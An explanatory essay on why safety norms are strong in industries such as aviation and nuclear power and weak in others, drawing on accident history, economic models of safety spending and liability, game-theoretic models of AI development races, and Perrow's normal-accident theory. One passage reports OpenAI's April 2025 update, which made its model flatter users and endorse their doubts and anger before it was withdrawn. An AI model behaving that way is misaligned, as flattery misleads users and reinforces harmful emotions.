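# Why safety norms take hold in some industries and not in others

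## What it means for an industry to put safety first

A safety norm is a shared expectation in an industry about what companies must or must not do to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. These norms are much stronger in some industries than in others. Airlines and nuclear operators have a reputation for treating safety as a condition of doing business, while software companies have a reputation for releasing products quickly and fixing them later. Economists, sociologists and accident investigators have offered explanations for the difference. Their explanations now bear on whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology will accept safety limits that the law does not force on them.

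Two episodes from the autumn of 2025 show the contrast. On 28 November, after an incident on a single aircraft, the aircraft maker Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family of airliners. According to the British aviation magazine FLYER (2025), the aircraft had pitched down briefly without a command from the pilots, and the suspected cause was a computer that helps to steer it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered operators to replace or modify the computer before the next flight. The alert covered about 6,000 aircraft and came on the American Thanksgiving weekend, although Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) described the link between the fault and the incident as "possible but unproven". By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed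 the work.

That same autumn Microsoft released a new version of Windows 11 with two faults it had already confirmed. Some programs could not play copy-protected discs or television, and some updates would not install from a shared network folder. Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 version 25H2 issues and offers potential workarounds* reports no workaround for the first fault, which Microsoft promised to fix in future updates. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 update history* (2025) traces the second to updates from late May onwards, and lists the later updates that addressed both.

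Releasing software with known defects is an old practice. BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code* (2000) reported that, days before the launch of Windows 2000, Microsoft's programmers received an internal memo saying that customers did not want a product with "over 63,000 potential known defects". Many of these were trivial, and some only recorded confusion about how a feature should work. The memo also ordered the programmers to fix them, so someone senior cared. But Microsoft had declared the code final two months earlier, and the launch went ahead.

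A film that will not play hurts nobody, and shipping Windows was a reasonable decision. Airbus acted under a regulator's close supervision. It would therefore be unfair to explain the difference between these episodes by virtue alone.

### The terms

Safety norms are shared across an industry, while each organisation has its own safety culture, which is the set of values, beliefs and habits that determine how its people weigh safety against other goals. Commercial pressure is the influence of profit, competition, investors and deadlines on those decisions. Airlines face it, for example, on a holiday weekend when their aircraft are full.

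Self-regulation means that an industry sets and polices its own rules, with or without the backing of a government regulator. US nuclear operators have inspected and graded one another since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, to limit or check its own conduct. A company can make such a promise without having the culture to keep it, and an industry can follow an unwritten norm. In practice, these categories overlap. The A320 alert began as a manufacturer's request and became a legal order within hours, so it is hard to know what airlines would have done with the request alone.

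### Where "safety culture" came from

The phrase "safety culture" entered official use after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. That August, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, met Soviet experts in Vienna. The phrase first appeared in the resulting *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group at first mainly blamed the operators' actions, but in 1992 it shifted the main blame to the reactor's design. Both times, it found that a poor safety culture was an underlying cause of the disaster.

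For some years people used the term "safety culture" without agreeing on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. On this definition, a company that puts production first has no safety culture. The psychologist James Reason thought the wording described an ideal and gave no means of reaching it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), he preferred a British definition from 1993, under which every organisation has a safety culture, whether good or poor. That definition is better for comparing industries because it does not assume that safety comes first. There is still no single agreed definition, and *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several.

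According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the aviation industry did not treat safety culture as a major concern even after an airliner crashed at Kegworth in England in 1989. Good training, sound procedures and formal safety management seemed to be enough. Then two aircraft collided on a runway at Milan's Linate airport in 2001, and two more collided in the air over Überlingen, on Lake Constance, in 2002. Both accidents involved air traffic management, and after them the air traffic organisations began to treat safety culture as a major concern.

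Eurocontrol borrowed a method from the nuclear industry and turned it into a staff questionnaire followed by confidential workshops. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Curve*, describe how it spread. Four countries tried it in 2005, but progress was slow until a 2010 meeting where several chief executives told their peers they could trust it. By the time of the article, 33 European states had used it. Airlines and aircraft makers began trying it later.

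### Signs that safety is core

The IAEA's advisers expected every organisation that read their description to reply, "But this is what we do already". They therefore looked for tangible evidence, reasoning that attitudes can't be seen but have visible effects on what people do.

One sign that an industry puts safety first is that people have the power to stop work. In the IAEA account, a nuclear operator's policy states that safety overrides production and project schedules when necessary, and a large organisation has an internal unit that oversees safety and reports to senior management. Designers at Airbus told Kirwan and colleagues that they had to resolve any safety issue before going on, even if production slipped. This evidence is weak because the designers were describing themselves in a workshop. The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 is an opposite case that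 is harder to dispute. Before the drilling rig blew out, the contractor Halliburton had prepared cement for the well that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the US commission on the spill, reports that Halliburton's managers onshore let the job continue anyway, apparently without first confirming a good test result.

A closely related question is who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete. Either the people who want to proceed must show that it is safe, or the people who object must show that it is not. In the A320 case, an unproven link was enough to ground aircraft. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put the burden on those who objected when it released an update in April 2025 that made its model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*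 (2025), reports that the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results, launched the update, and began to withdraw it three days later. It described the launch as "the wrong call" and voluntarily committed to blocking future launches on such qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. The burden can also shift without anyone deciding that it should, through what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a rule come to seem normal because no disaster follows.

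Whether people report near misses depends largely on what happens to those who do. The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States offers pilots a bargain with exact terms, which Reason sets out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
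- the pilot has no other violation on record in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent in a written report within ten days.

Reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System go to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and an average of more than 2,500 a month in 1995. British Airways ran a scheme on similar principles. Its filing rate more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in its two gravest categories fell by two-thirds in two years. The fall in grave reports suggests that filings rose because staff trusted the scheme more, rather than because flying had become more dangerous, though the airline was grading its own incidents. On the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, 46 per cent of respondents to a crew survey weeks before the blowout felt that some of their colleagues feared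 reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

A company's commitment to safety is tested when budgets shrink, because in a good year it can afford a safety programme whether or not it believes in one. The oil company BP set targets to cut the budget of its Texas City refinery by 25 per cent in 1999 and another 25 per cent in 2005, though much of the plant was in disrepair. It also reduced training and staffing. In 2002 it considered removing the outdated equipment that later caused an explosion, but decided against it, partly because of cost. The explosion, in March 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. These findings come from the US Chemical Safety Board, and *Changing Business as Usual* draws the board's work together.

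### Aviation's early record

Airlines did not have these habits from the start. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* describes a "tombstone mentality", in which new rules mostly followed deaths. According to Time (1960), scheduled US passenger aircraft had nine fatal crashes in 1959, which killed 294 people, and there were 18 fatal accidents in total when cargo, charter and training flights were included. The death rate per passenger mile was almost double that of 1958.

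The economist Ian Savage found that about 110 passengers a year died in US airline crashes in both the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, even though the miles passengers flew grew almost 35-fold. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999), he credits much of this improvement to equipment. Accident rates fell steeply when jets and better air traffic control arrived in the 1960s, then changed little after 1980, when the technology stopped improving. In the late 1970s, small commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as large ones. They caught up after the government overhauled their safety rules in 1978 and they replaced piston engines with turboprops.

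Airline safety later began to improve again. Scheduled US airlines had 49 accidents in 2000, two of them fatal, according to *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* (2022) from Airlines for America, the airlines' trade body. In 2014 they had 27, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2015) noted that it was the fifth year in a row without a passenger death.

Most of the fall in aviation's risk came before anyone in the industry spoke of safety culture, and any theory of why aviation is safe has to account for that. Machines and regulation caused a good part of the fall. An industry can evidently acquire strong safety norms over several decades, but it is much less clear that aviation's norms came before the improvement.

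### Comparing one industry with another

Accident rates look like the natural way to rank industries, but a rate depends on what goes underneath the line. The US government's Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* divides airline accidents by miles, by departures or by flight hours, and the choice changes the story. Savage worked out the average yearly change in risk for large US airlines on three measures:

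| Measure | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile flown by passengers | −3.7% | −14.1% | −7.4% | −16.4% | +32.8% |
| All accidents per departure | −0.4% | −5.6% | −8.2% | −2.1% | +0.8% |
| Fatal accidents per departure | −2.2% | −3.9% | −7.9% | +0.6% | −13.4% |

Five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996 distort the last two figures in the first row, which average −4.3 per cent a year over the two decades. The measures still differ widely. Over the 1960s as a whole, deaths per mile fell by nearly four-fifths, while fatal accidents per departure fell by about a third.

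Deaths per mile fell partly because journeys got longer. Most crashes happen at take-off or landing, so the danger of a flight hardly depends on its length. If the average journey doubles from 500 to 1,000 miles, as it nearly did in the United States after 1950, deaths per mile fall by half even if each flight is just as dangerous. Crashes also became easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 per cent of those aboard in the 1950s and under 40 per cent by the 1990s.

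*Airline Safety: The Last Decade* measures safety by the risk of death per flight, which avoids the distance problem. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one, one that kills a quarter of them counts as a quarter, and the total is divided by the number of flights. For the main US domestic airlines in 1977–86, the risk was about one in eleven million, a tenth of what it had been in the early 1960s. There is no common unit for comparing airlines with nuclear plants, where safety is measured in events per year of reactor operation, let alone with software.

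A safety rate can also mislead because of which incidents it counts. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, a period that includes the Texas City refinery explosion. Its injury figures counted slips and sprains, which are a poor guide to whether a refinery will explode.

Safety also varies widely within an industry. Reason calculated that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from one in 260,000 on the worst airlines to one in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. He attributed most of this gap to safety culture, because airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. He may be right, but airlines also differ in wealth, in the airports they use and in the quality of the air traffic control around them. To account for differences like these, an earlier study of 58 airlines,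 *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings*, tried to compare carriers whose routes overlapped. People who cite aviation as a model of safety therefore usually mean its best airlines. Attitudes to safety also vary within companies. Staff at Airbus told Kirwan and colleagues that sensitivity to safety differed considerably between departments.

A low accident rate may also reflect less dangerous work. A high-reliability organisation, one that runs a dangerous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents, may still have more deaths than a careless company whose product cannot kill anyone, such as a games publisher. Where disasters are rare, a clean record can be luck. BP's offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico reportedly had an excellent safety record in the years before the Deepwater Horizon exploded and killed 11 men.

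## Economic models of how much safety a company will buy

Suppose that a company cares about nothing except its own costs. It will still buy some safety, because accidents are expensive, and the amount will depend on features of its business that have little to do with its character. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, models this choice for an airline. The expected safety cost of a typical flight is:

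ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

- S is the level of safety, meaning the chance that the flight ends without a crash. The chance of a crash is therefore 1 − S.
- e(S) is the cost of prevention, such as better pilots, more training, more rest and more maintenance.
- D is the damage that a typical crash does to the airline.

The cost of prevention rises more and more steeply as safety, S, approaches 1, while the expected cost of crashes falls in a straight line, so their sum is U-shaped. Total cost is lowest where e′(S) = D, where e′(S) is the cost of one more unit of safety and D is what that unit saves. An airline below this level of safety could cut its costs and please its passengers by becoming safer, so no rational airline would stay there. An airline will go above this level only if somebody pays it to.

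D includes only the airline's own losses. Savage counts the wrecked aircraft, the staff's lost work and medical bills, and whatever compensation the law requires for passengers, cargo owners and people on the ground. A family's grief therefore counts only to the extent that a court makes the airline pay for it. Savage also includes later losses from higher insurance premiums, passengers who stay away and investors who demand a better return.

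### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on D. Let p be the probability of an accident in a given year, and let prevention cost c/p, so that halving the risk doubles the bill. The company then chooses p to minimise c/p + pD. Setting the derivative, −c/p² + D, to zero gives the cheapest level of risk:

p = √(c/D)

| Case | c | Damage the company pays for | Yearly accident probability | Yearly prevention spending |
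|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all the harm | $10,000 | $1 billion | 0.32% | $3.2 million |
| Company pays for 1% of the harm | $10,000 | $10 million | 3.2% | $0.32 million |
| Caution costs 100 times as much | $1 million | $1 billion | 3.2% | $32 million |

In the second case, the accident still does $1 billion of harm, but the company pays for only $10 million of it. Compared with the first case, the company saves about $2.8 million a year on prevention, while the expected harm rises by about $28 million a year. This can happen without any ill intent, because the company's accounts leave out most of the harm.

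The third company is just as dangerous as the second, yet it spends ten times as much on prevention as the first. A large safety budget is therefore poor evidence of safety unless one also knows how expensive caution is in that business. The reason caution is expensive also matters. If it delays a useful medicine, society loses too, and a 3 per cent risk might be worth taking. If the company would only lose its lead over a rival, the rival gains much of what the company loses, so the company is counting a loss that society hardly bears.

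The curve c/p is an arbitrary choice. Another curve would give different figures, but companies would still have more accidents when accidents cost them less or caution costs them more.

### What should make industries differ

The second case in the table is an example of external harm, the part of an accident's cost that falls on people other than the company. When a plane crashes, the airline harms its own customers and loses an expensive aircraft, but a chemical plant can poison neighbours who never bought anything from it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) treats companies that injure strangers separately from companies that injure their customers. Customers who know of a danger can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, whereas strangers have to rely on the law.

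Legal liability has a limited effect on safety because a company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Being liable for $100,000 is no worse for this person than being liable for $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it would not have done so had it been forced to cover all the losses, and it may then spend too little on running the plant safely. In the worked example, a company with only $10 million in assets would choose the 3.2 per cent risk even if the courts held it liable for the full $1 billion.

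Shavell shows that the legal rule affects how much care injurers take. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes. The poorest injurers then take no care, and care increases with wealth. A negligence rule works better because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the injurer will have to pay.

Insurance is a limited remedy, because the person with $30,000 has little reason to buy it. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 that this person could never have paid. Insurance can also weaken the motive to be careful, unless the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but checking how well it trains its operators is much harder. Shavell (2005) later analysed laws that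 would require people to hold minimum assets, or to carry insurance, before they engage in a dangerous activity.

Some injurers never end up in court, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If victims can trace only one accident in four to the company that caused it, the company's expected D falls to a quarter and its cheapest p doubles. Delay has a similar effect. A company that discounts at 8 per cent a year treats a $1 billion bill due in thirty years as about $100 million today, which raises p in the worked example from 0.3 to 1 per cent. Plane crashes are at the other extreme, since the aircraft's operator is known within hours.

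What a company spends on prevention also depends on how much of the cost it can pass on to its customers. If it can charge them for 99 per cent of its safety spending, it will behave as if c were $100, and the cheapest p drops to about 0.03 per cent. Nuclear utilities under price regulation could often recover such costs from their customers. In a competitive market, a company can raise its prices to cover a precaution only if its rivals have to take the precaution too. A rule that binds every company can therefore cost each of them less than committing to the same precaution alone.

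These considerations fit airlines fairly well but nuclear power badly. A reactor accident can ruin people far from the plant and cost more than the operator owns, so from the arguments about external harm and limited assets, we would expect nuclear operators to be careless. Yet they have a reputation for being careful. Either that reputation is wrong or something outside the basic model makes them careful, such as regulation or the fear that one operator's accident will discredit them all.

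### Why airlines do not compete on safety

Savage reports that similar airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records and seldom mention safety in their advertising. Yet Savage's model implies that, if passengers value safety, some airlines will sell more of it at a higher price. Two equally safe airlines would compete on price until neither made a profit. If they offered different levels of safety, they would attract different passengers and could both charge more than their costs.

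His main explanation is that passengers can't judge the safety they would be paying for. Crashes are so rare that passengers can learn little from an airline's recent record, and when one happens, the cause may be the weather or bad luck. Information about training and maintenance is mostly unavailable, and even professionals are unsure how to judge risk from it. An airline that spent more than its rivals on safety would have to charge higher fares, and passengers would notice only the fares.

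In the extreme version of this argument, which goes back to the economist George Akerlof, every airline would offer only the cheapest level of safety. Savage thinks this hasn't happened, partly because passengers can still recognise a notoriously bad airline. They also dread crashes. When Fischhoff and colleagues asked people in 1978 about 30 common risks, commercial aviation got the highest score for dread, well above handguns. Passengers therefore put pressure on aviation as a whole, even though they can't rank most airlines by safety.

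Passengers may be able to rank some airlines by safety. Savage cites work by Arnold Barnett, who found that between 2000 and 2007 the risk of death per flight was about one in 14 million on airlines from rich countries such as Canada and Japan, and about one in 800,000 on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries. Where these airlines serve the same routes, a difference that large could affect which one people choose, though Savage knew of no study that had tested this.

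Advertising safety also reminds people of crashes, which could hurt every airline. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

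Gioino thinks that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is making a similar mistake by talking so much about safety, because it implies that AI in general is unsafe. The polls in the article show widespread distrust of AI, but they can't show that talk of safety caused it. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. The article also reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers. They differ from airline passengers because a business that builds a product on an AI model may have to pay when the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which such businesses will pay more for a safer AI model, and competition among them generally increases the developer's investment in safety. This incentive depends on how well customers can tell which AI model is safer,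 and it doesn't protect third parties whom neither company has to compensate.

Hidden quality also lets companies cheat. An airline can cut maintenance, keep charging the normal fare and look no different from its rivals. It saves money immediately, but its crash rate may not visibly rise for several years. Savage notes that the temptation is strongest near bankruptcy, which can shield the airline from the cost of later crashes. This is Shavell's problem again, because a failing company has little left to lose. Managers may also have a more innocent motive, hoping the savings will keep the airline in business until conditions improve. Some statistical studies have found that less profitable airlines have more accidents, mainly among smaller carriers.

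### Racing to be first

Companies also have a reason to limit precautions when the first to finish takes most of the reward, because precautions can make them lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first truly powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

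A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility. At h = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at h = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skimping on safety adds at most one point to a team's score, so the maximum skill, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

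In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × h more to it than losing to a rival, so it expects to gain εsh/μ. But disaster also becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(hn). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(hn), or zero if μ is at least as large as hn.

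If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(hn − h + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best team and the second best matters. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and h is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.5, and would prefer that to letting the leader win. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.8, the gap divided by h, before the runner-up stops wanting to overtake.

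With μ set at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, h = 1 | 5 teams, h = 1 | 2 teams, h = 0.5 | 5 teams, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower hostility reduces the danger in every case. Extra teams usually increase it, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by gambling. But extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 4 and h at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

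Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. When hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety brings little advantage.

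In this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, so no team is pushing the harm onto outsiders. The teams still cut corners on safety, because a team that holds back may suffer a rival's disaster anyway. The model leaves out laws, customers and insurers, and it covers only one race with one winner, after which the teams never interact again.

### Races with more than one round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them and moves v times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that skips them half the time has half that probability. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others take them at first and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whichever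 strategy earns more.

When a large prize is within reach, the outcome depends on r, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its gains, and v, the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If r is below 1 − 1/v, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and unsafe development spreads. If r is above 1 − 1/(3v), safe development spreads. Between these two values, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development still spreads because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. With v = 1.5, this middle range runs from a risk of 33 per cent to 78 per cent.

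Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the middle range of risk and does damage below it. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Counting harm to bystanders would make unsafe development look worse, so regulation could be justified at lower risks too. When the prize is far off, steady income matters more than winning, and safe strategies often prevail without regulation.

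More recent models cover companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the more companies there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. A company in this position could sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can, because a common rule would let it slow down without falling behind. It could also gain by committing to go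 slower if rivals believed it, because they would then slow down too.

Some companies might act safely without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two profit-seeking firms that can each change speed at any moment, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When the firms are equally capable and only slightly past the safe level, both may pause until safety research catches up. If they are too far past it, they race. Patience, fast progress in safety and a greater danger of disaster all make pausing more likely, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

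Secrecy also has a different effect when companies can respond to each other. According to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. *Racing to the Precipice* found that secrecy helps. The findings probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much to gamble. Companies that interact repeatedly can also use information to check that a rival is still holding back. Real AI developers are closer to the repeated case, so the argument for secrecy looks weak.

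### What happens when people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played such a race in pairs as rival companies. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and the player in front when it ended won a prize. Unsafe moves paid more in the short run, but they increased the winner's chance of losing everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

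The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe play either. People were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The setbacks also harmed only the player, so the experiment leaves out harm to others, which matters most in real industries.

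Intelligence Rising is a much looser role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players acting as companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, though in some games players had agreed to pause development at an earlier stage.

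This is striking because many of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, but it is weak evidence about real companies. The three facilitators had helped design the game and decided the results of many moves by their own judgement. They then wrote up what they remembered, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave each team conditions for victory, and players have a strong reason to gamble on the last turn when a game is about to end. No player had shareholders or faced a lawsuit. The games show that people who understand a risk can talk themselves into taking it, but not how often a real board of directors would.

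### Two limits of the economic approach

In these models, reducing risk is worthwhile only up to a point. In the worked example, reducing p to zero would cost an infinite amount, and even a company that paid for every dollar of harm would accept a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster each year. Savage points out that minimum safety standards can price some passengers out of flying. But the best level of spending can be very high when the harm is large enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head.

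A more serious difficulty is that companies don't know their own p. The formula assumes that managers know how much risk a given sum will remove, and Savage doubts that even airlines know this. Accidents in complex systems usually happen when several defences fail together, so a company can choose its training and equipment without knowing what level of safety they will produce. It can't learn much from its accident record either. In the worked example, a company with a yearly risk of 3.2 per cent has a 73 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, and a company ten times safer has a 97 per cent chance. After ten years without an accident, the managers of both companies could honestly believe that they were running a safe business. Savage cites the aviation writer John Nance, who argued that airline executives in charge of maintenance found it hard to resist budget cuts after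 deregulation because they could not say how much risk a particular cut would add.

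## Organisational theories of how safety norms form and decay

Managers have to decide how much of a risk to accept even when they cannot measure it. Sociologists and engineers have studied how organisations make these decisions, and why strict safety habits last for decades in some places and fade in others. They look at routines, investigations and pressures inside an industry, which the economic models mostly leave out.

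### Accidents that come with the design

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

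Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is so little slack that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow also included work with DNA in this group. In these systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the design, though it may be very rare. Extra safeguards help only partly because they add more parts that can interact.

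Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the equipment, and an organisation can hardly do both. If this is right, industries differ in safety mainly because their technologies differ, and good management can't close the gap. Perrow therefore wanted society to redesign, shrink or abandon the most dangerous systems.

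The accident record does not fit Perrow's theory well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that airliners and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as much simpler, has a long history of deaths. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous factories that he wrongly classed as safe, which is unfair because his chart lists chemical plants beside reactors. A defender could reply that most accidents are ordinary component failures and that the theory covers only the rare kind, but then a good safety record could never count against it. Perrow concluded that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal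 accidents in his sense, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case.

### Who pays and who investigates

Perrow's account of why companies fail to prevent avoidable accidents is more useful for explaining safety norms. He blames pressure to produce, investigators with a stake in the result, and companies' ability to pass the cost of accidents to the public. Investigators tend to blame the operators first, which lets the company avoid a redesign. Government inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas in 1985. After the leak, they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

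He also describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. It hired more traders, cut its staff of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up risky properties. Fires and explosions increased, but the trading profits more than covered the claims. Insurers can discipline careless companies, as Shavell's work suggests, but only while their profits depend on avoiding claims.

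Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) calls air transport "error-avoiding" and shipping "error-inducing" because the industries face different pressures to prevent accidents. Airline passengers include wealthy and influential people, who can stop flying after a crash. Ships' crews have much less influence, and the victims of an oil spill are scattered. When a ship is lost, the captain is easy to blame, and owners can register their vessels in countries with lax rules. In US aviation, by contrast, the agency that investigates crashes is separate from the one that regulates airlines, so its staff can criticise the regulator too.

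Later evidence on shipping supports him. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) studied inquiries into tanker and ferry accidents. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, insurers and national authorities had to compete for business and stopped acting as a check on shipowners. Owners also influenced the classification societies that set technical standards for ships.

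Influential victims can't be the whole explanation, though. Wealthy people were already flying in the 1950s, when crashes were common. Their influence may have given airlines and governments a reason to improve safety, but it could not give them the knowledge to do so.

### Organisations that rarely fail

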